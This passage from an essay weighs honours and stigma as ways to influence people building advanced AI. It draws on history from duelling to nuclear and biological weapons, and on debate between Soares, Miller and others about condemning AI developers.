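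On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a different commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They also said OpenAI had paused work in September on its most capable models, at "a real competitive cost". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

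A developer who badly wanted to be first could refuse to step aside but still sincerely agree to shared limits, because under those limits no rival gets the glory either. So the November commitment is a weaker test of motive than the 2018 promise, but it may be easier to get proud people to keep it.

### Nations that want to be first

Governments also compete for standing. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations. A state may want the bomb because it offers security against enemies, because it suits politicians or officials at home, or because leaders think a great modern country should have one. On the last explanation, the bomb is a national symbol, rather like a national airline or an Olympic team.

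Sagan used France as an example. France faced the same Soviet threat as other European countries that didn't build a bomb, but Charles de Gaulle saw nuclear weapons as a way to restore French greatness after a humiliating war and the loss of colonies. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. By then many states had signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Sagan argued that Ukraine's leaders wanted the prestige of following it. Security and money mattered too. Ukraine didn't have full control of the warheads, and it received aid for giving them up. Many Ukrainians have regretted the decision since Russia's invasions.

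When Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, any of Sagan's explanations might apply. He could be worried about Chinese weapons, appealing to voters or thinking of national glory, and we can't tell which from the remark alone. The motive affects what kind of agreement could work. A government that fears its rival will want proof that the rival has stopped, whereas one that mainly wants to look great might settle for being first at something less dangerous.

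## Honouring or stigmatising the people who build dangerous AI

People who build dangerous AI get their prestige from others, who therefore have some control over how much they receive. At the moment, prize committees and magazines mostly add to it. Some critics would rather stigmatise the work, using shared disapproval to lower its standing or that of the people who do it. Stigma has helped to end some terrible customs, but here it could also drive the most conscientious people out of AI companies.

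### What the prizes reward

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for making deep neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI, "a critical component of computing", according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Google funds the award, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the ‘the Nobel Prize of computing’*. In 2024, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

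Judges can award any of these prizes without endorsing the building of superintelligence. The three Turing winners now disagree sharply about whether AI could kill everyone, but the results they were honoured for are valid whoever is right. Fritz Haber won the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, which led to cheap fertiliser. He had also run Germany's poison gas programme, and many scientists in the Allied countries were furious about the award, but the judges could admire his work on ammonia without approving of the gas. The protein system is an easier case, because it is a narrow tool that might help patients without anyone building superintelligence.

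A prize does help the winner's other projects, since Hassabis can presumably recruit more easily for any project as a Nobel laureate. It can also help people warn about the dangers of AI. Hinton used his speech at the Nobel banquet to say that we have no idea whether we can stay in control of beings more intelligent than ourselves.

Time's choice of the "Architects of AI" as its 2025 Person of the Year was closer to an endorsement. The magazine gives the title for influence "for better or for worse", so Deseret News (2025) describes it as recognising impact and not necessarily virtue. *TIME names ‘Architects of AI’ its Person of the Year* points out that the 1938 choice was Adolf Hitler. But although Time had picked the personal computer in 1982, this time it deliberately picked people over the technology and praised them "for delivering the age of thinking machines", according to Fortune's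 *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025). Time's editor, Sam Jacobs, wrote that there would be "no turning back or opting out" (Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025)). If nobody can opt out, we can hardly blame the architects for carrying on, so the honour came with a version of the excuse that someone else will build AI anyway.

One way to tell whether an honour endorses a project is to ask whether the honour would still make sense if the project ended badly. If thinking machines took control, a prize for predicting protein shapes would still make sense, but praise for delivering those machines would read very differently.

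### How duelling and foot-binding lost their honour

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that good arguments are rarely enough to end an immoral practice. *Unshackling a great notion* (Reisz, 2010), an interview with Appiah, explains that people widely agreed that duelling, foot-binding and the slave trade were wrong long before effective movements arose against them. On Appiah's account, these practices declined when they became dishonourable.

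British gentlemen fought duels against the law and their own religion because refusing a challenge would lose them the respect of their peers. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea for questioning his motives in print, and critics said Wellington had made himself look ridiculous. By 1851, when Sir William Gregory was ready to fight over the concealed ownership of a horse, even his own second wondered whether death was the right penalty for such a lie. According to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, men of lower rank had by then taken up duelling too, so it no longer marked anyone out as a gentleman.

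Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, even though critics had long objected that it was painful. The scholar Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule so much as footbinding", and the custom largely disappeared within a few decades. Many British workers, some of them racist, came to oppose slavery because it implied that hard physical labour was degrading.

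Appiah distinguishes peer honour, which everyone in good standing has equally, from competitive honour, which goes to those who excel. A Turing Award gives a researcher competitive honour. Stigma threatens her peer honour, but only if it comes from people whose respect she wants. The Duke of Wellington cared what other gentlemen thought, and an AI researcher may likewise care much more about her colleagues' opinion than a stranger's.

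Honour may not deserve all the credit for these reforms. Demetriou (2013), in a review of *The Honor Code*, suggests that somebody could write a similar book about religion, which also held reforms back until people reinterpreted it. Krause (2011), in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, objects that the cases mostly show people worrying about their reputation, whereas honour also requires self-respect based on a code of conduct. Her distinction matters for AI because a company that worries only about its reputation can hire publicists or keep its work secret, while an engineer whose self-respect depends on a code will refuse to cut corners even when nobody is watching.

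### When the harm is only a prediction

Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?* lists three signs, suggested by Appiah, that later generations will condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it. The second is that its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering those arguments. The third is that its supporters avoid learning things that would trouble them.

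Building superintelligence shows the first sign clearly. It shows the second in part, because many builders say they must beat their rivals, though others make the moral argument that AI will save lives. The third fits a company that cancels a worrying safety test, but not Carlsmith, who published the case against his own job. The signs also fit practices that may never be condemned, such as driving. Most drivers know that cars kill people, say they need a car and prefer not to dwell on the deaths.

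A bigger difference is that anyone could see the broken feet footbinding caused, whereas deaths from superintelligence are still only predicted. In Appiah's cases, many of the people involved already agreed that the practice was wrong. A change in what was honourable freed them to act on that belief, but would not have given it to them. Stigma might therefore influence a builder who puts *p* at 10% and feels uneasy about it, but it gives LeCun no reason to change his mind.

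Scientists sometimes disgrace a colleague over a harm that hasn't happened. In 2018 the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Nobody had shown that the girls were ill, but biologists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. The biologists could act quickly because nearly all of them thought the experiment premature, a level of agreement that AI researchers are nowhere near.

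Appiah's advice for ending honour killings may be more useful here than his history. A Pakistani human rights lawyer used the killers' own code against them by asking what sort of honour there was in killing an unarmed woman. Engineers have a code too, and most would be ashamed to open a bridge without knowing whether it would stand. A critic can ask what kind of engineer launches a system without knowing how to control it. Engineers can take that question seriously without accepting a *p* of 10%, because even a 1% chance of collapse would disgrace any bridge designer.

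### Soares on speaking plainly

Critics can also talk about the danger without shaming anybody. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who fear AI should say so loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment and will treat the fear of extinction as shameful if the speaker does.

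Soares had advised friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. They didn't take the advice, and the governor vetoed a weakened version. One friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt to protect established companies. In his view, people notice that asking for annual reports is an odd response to a technology you think will kill everyone. He admits the episode fits both explanations equally well.

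His better evidence is how people received the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked to endorse it, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. His friend moved slightly towards his view, but was still unsure that boldness would have worked in 2023.

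Events since then support Soares to some extent. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning that regulation would set America behind China. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. That remark doesn't commit Cruz to voting for regulation, but he was at least talking about the danger itself. Plain speech is also easier to justify than stigma, since an honest warning is useful even to people who end up disagreeing with it.

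### Whether to condemn the person or the work

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied to Soares in 2025 that warnings about AI weren't enough. He wanted people to call those who lead, staff, fund and defend the AI industry evil, and to ostracise them. He argued that you would denounce a stranger who endangered your children, so someone who says that AI may kill everyone but stays polite to its builders looks insincere. Critics can't take away a researcher's salary, but they can make her job shameful without waiting for an election or a treaty. Once she had felt the shame, Miller would let her redeem herself by blowing the whistle, telling the public what she knew and joining the campaign against superintelligence.

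Several people who share his fears would condemn the work without condemning the people who do it. One thought it fine to tell a researcher that her work is evil, but thought that calling her evil would make it harder for her to change her mind gradually. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for some hooligans to die, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Another was willing to say that AI staff were committing an atrocity, but not that they had rotten characters, because people who do terrible things in one setting often behave well in others. He added that if you ostracise someone and turn out to be wrong, an apology hardly makes up for the harm.

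Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation had failed. His complaint about the results is fair, but it doesn't show that insults would have done better. An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted that they would. He said that he did the job because he took the danger seriously, and that he would not want to talk to people who made Nazi comparisons. The discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and much of the researcher's extended family had died in the Holocaust. The researcher also thought that radicals often set their own causes back. Miller replied that he was not a radical, because the heads of the leading companies had acknowledged the same risk and differed from him only in being willing to take it.

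Miller and the researcher were partly arguing about different audiences. The researcher was well placed to say how insults affect people like him, but Miller also hoped to influence the public. Another critic warned that shaming people works only once most of the public agrees, because before that onlookers may side with the target, as they do when a vegan calls meat eaters murderers. Miller thought that most people were already worried about AI and needed to learn that they were the majority. AI developers are also easier to condemn than meat eaters, because most of the public doesn't build AI, though people who use it every day may feel accused too.

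Oliver Habryka agreed with Miller that people who build superintelligence should face social consequences, but objected to extending them to everyone associated with it, such as people who work on stopping AI or on self-driving cars. Miller largely accepted this, but he dismisses much of the safety work at AI companies as public relations. How his campaign would affect the staff of those companies depends largely on whether he is right about that.

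### Who leaves when the work becomes shameful

Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers are careful, meaning they would report a bad test result or argue for delaying a launch. Stigma drives out 15 of them and only 5 of the others, because careful people mind doing wrong more. The company loses 20% of its researchers, which slows it down, but the share who are careful falls from 30% to about 19%.

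Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much each change matters. Let *a* be the risk added when the careful share falls by one percentage point, and *b* the risk removed when the workforce shrinks by 1%. Stigma lowers the risk if

20 × *b* > 11.25 × *a*,

which means that *a* has to be less than about 1.8 times *b*. If both are 0.1 percentage points of risk, the smaller workforce removes 2 points and the loss of careful people adds 1.1, so stigma helps. If *a* is 0.3, the loss adds 3.4 points and stigma does harm.

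The slowdown matters more when researchers are hard to replace and rivals lose staff too, so that everyone gets more time for safety work. The loss of careful people matters more when they can stop a launch. If managers ignore them, *a* is close to zero and losing them does little harm. In the worst case, the company hires 20 careless replacements and works as fast as before, but only 15% of its researchers are careful.

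Evidence from the tobacco industry suggests that a rich company can often hire replacements by paying more. In 1996 the economist Robert Frank reported that nearly nine in ten Cornell students he asked would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and that the typical student wanted about $15,000 a year more to work for Camel. That is roughly $30,000 today, or less than 6% of the $550,000 that Anthropic was offering some engineers. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski (2018) likewise found that executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earn more than comparable executives elsewhere. The stigma Miller wants is far harsher than a student's distaste for cigarettes, so companies would have to pay more to overcome it. Still, the people who accept the extra pay are likely to be those who mind the work least.

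Smoking in the United States has fallen from over 40% of adults in the mid-1960s to a little over 10%. It fell because customers quit and governments taxed cigarettes and banned smoking indoors, not because cigarette makers ran out of staff. Disapproval of smoking made those laws easier to pass.

The evidence from weapons work is similar. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1980s, when protesters regularly gathered at its gates. He found that its scientists had generally thought about the ethics of their work and believed that nuclear deterrence made it right. Biological weapons carry a much stronger stigma, backed by a 1972 treaty. This stigma has discouraged most governments, and few are known to have developed such weapons since. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then employed tens of thousands of people to make them, and the stigma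 led it to keep the programme secret.

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), Miller himself observes that the researchers who remain in controversial fields, such as behaviour genetics, are disagreeable and thick-skinned because everyone else left. He expects AI researchers to leave quickly because they are used to admiration. Both could be true, and a stigmatised AI company would then be left with hardened staff who had stopped listening to critics.

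His stronger point is that stigma can help get laws passed. Disgust at poison gas after the First World War helped countries agree to ban its use, and disapproval of human cloning in the 1990s made bans on it easier. An enforced limit on AI would bind careless researchers as well as careful ones, so it would matter much less who had resigned. Using stigma to help pass such a law is therefore more promising than relying on stigma alone.

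Withholding glory may also leave a frontier developer with a larger share of careful researchers than calling them evil would. Someone who joined for the prestige loses her main reason to stay if the prestige disappears, while a careful person who joined out of duty does not. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of them careful, and the loss of prestige leads 5 of the careful ones and 20 of the others to leave. The workforce shrinks by 25%, and the careful share rises from 30% to 33%. An awards committee could withhold a prize without insulting anyone, though nobody has measured how researchers would respond.

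### Honouring people who refuse

Honours can also go to people who turn the work down. Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project in 1944, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' meetings on disarmament that he had helped to found. The committee rewarded decades of work against nuclear weapons more than his resignation, and the prize came half a century too late to encourage his colleagues at Los Alamos to leave. In his Nobel lecture, he proposed an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

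Coxon got attention within hours, but attention is unpredictable. Lichtenberg compares his post, which had at least 100 million views, with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic drew about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's warning wasn't a hundred times better than Sharma's, but he spoke after public opinion had turned against data centres, and once a claim is everywhere it starts to seem more plausible whether or not it's true. Economists and lawyers call this an "availability cascade", a term Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein introduced. A researcher who is thinking of resigning can't count on becoming famous, and that may be a good thing, since fame would attract people who resign for the attention.

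Universities and foundations could provide more dependable support by offering jobs to people who leave, and prize committees could promise that researchers won't lose credit by delaying a dangerous experiment. Paul Berg, who had called for the pause on recombinant DNA research, still shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work in that field. If AI researchers expected the same treatment, they would have less reason to race.

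### What condemnation must not include

Miller rules out violence, and argues in his 2023 essay that it nearly always backfires because the movement loses its moral advantage. A more basic objection is that an attacker who claims to be defending everyone from a builder whose *p* is 10% is acting on a private estimate, so the unilateralist's curse applies to attackers as much as to builders. Among many frightened people, the one who resorts to violence is likely to be whoever most overestimates the good it would do. Killing a researcher would be murder, and it wouldn't stop a company with thousands of employees. Threats are wrong for much the same reasons, and they would also make employees more afraid to speak in public.

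Guilt by association is wrong too. In the same essay, Miller predicts that landlords might refuse to rent to AI researchers, nurseries might turn away their children, and the stigma might spread to caterers and cleaners. Miller takes no position there on whether such a backlash would be good. But a researcher's child hasn't endangered anybody, and a cleaner has contributed almost nothing to the risk. Critics of a safety researcher should ask what her work does before deciding it is public relations.

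Within those limits, critics can be very blunt. They can accurately tell a chief executive who puts *p* at 10% that he is taking a one-in-ten chance with their children's lives. Comparing him to Eichmann only gives him a reason to stop listening. The best targets are things he could stop doing, such as cancelling tests or lobbying against an agreement that his rivals would accept, and the criticism should end when he stops doing them. An engineer who resigns should not have to denounce her old colleagues before anyone will speak to her again. If she takes a job designing medical scanners, the company has lost her work, and her old critics can socialise with her.
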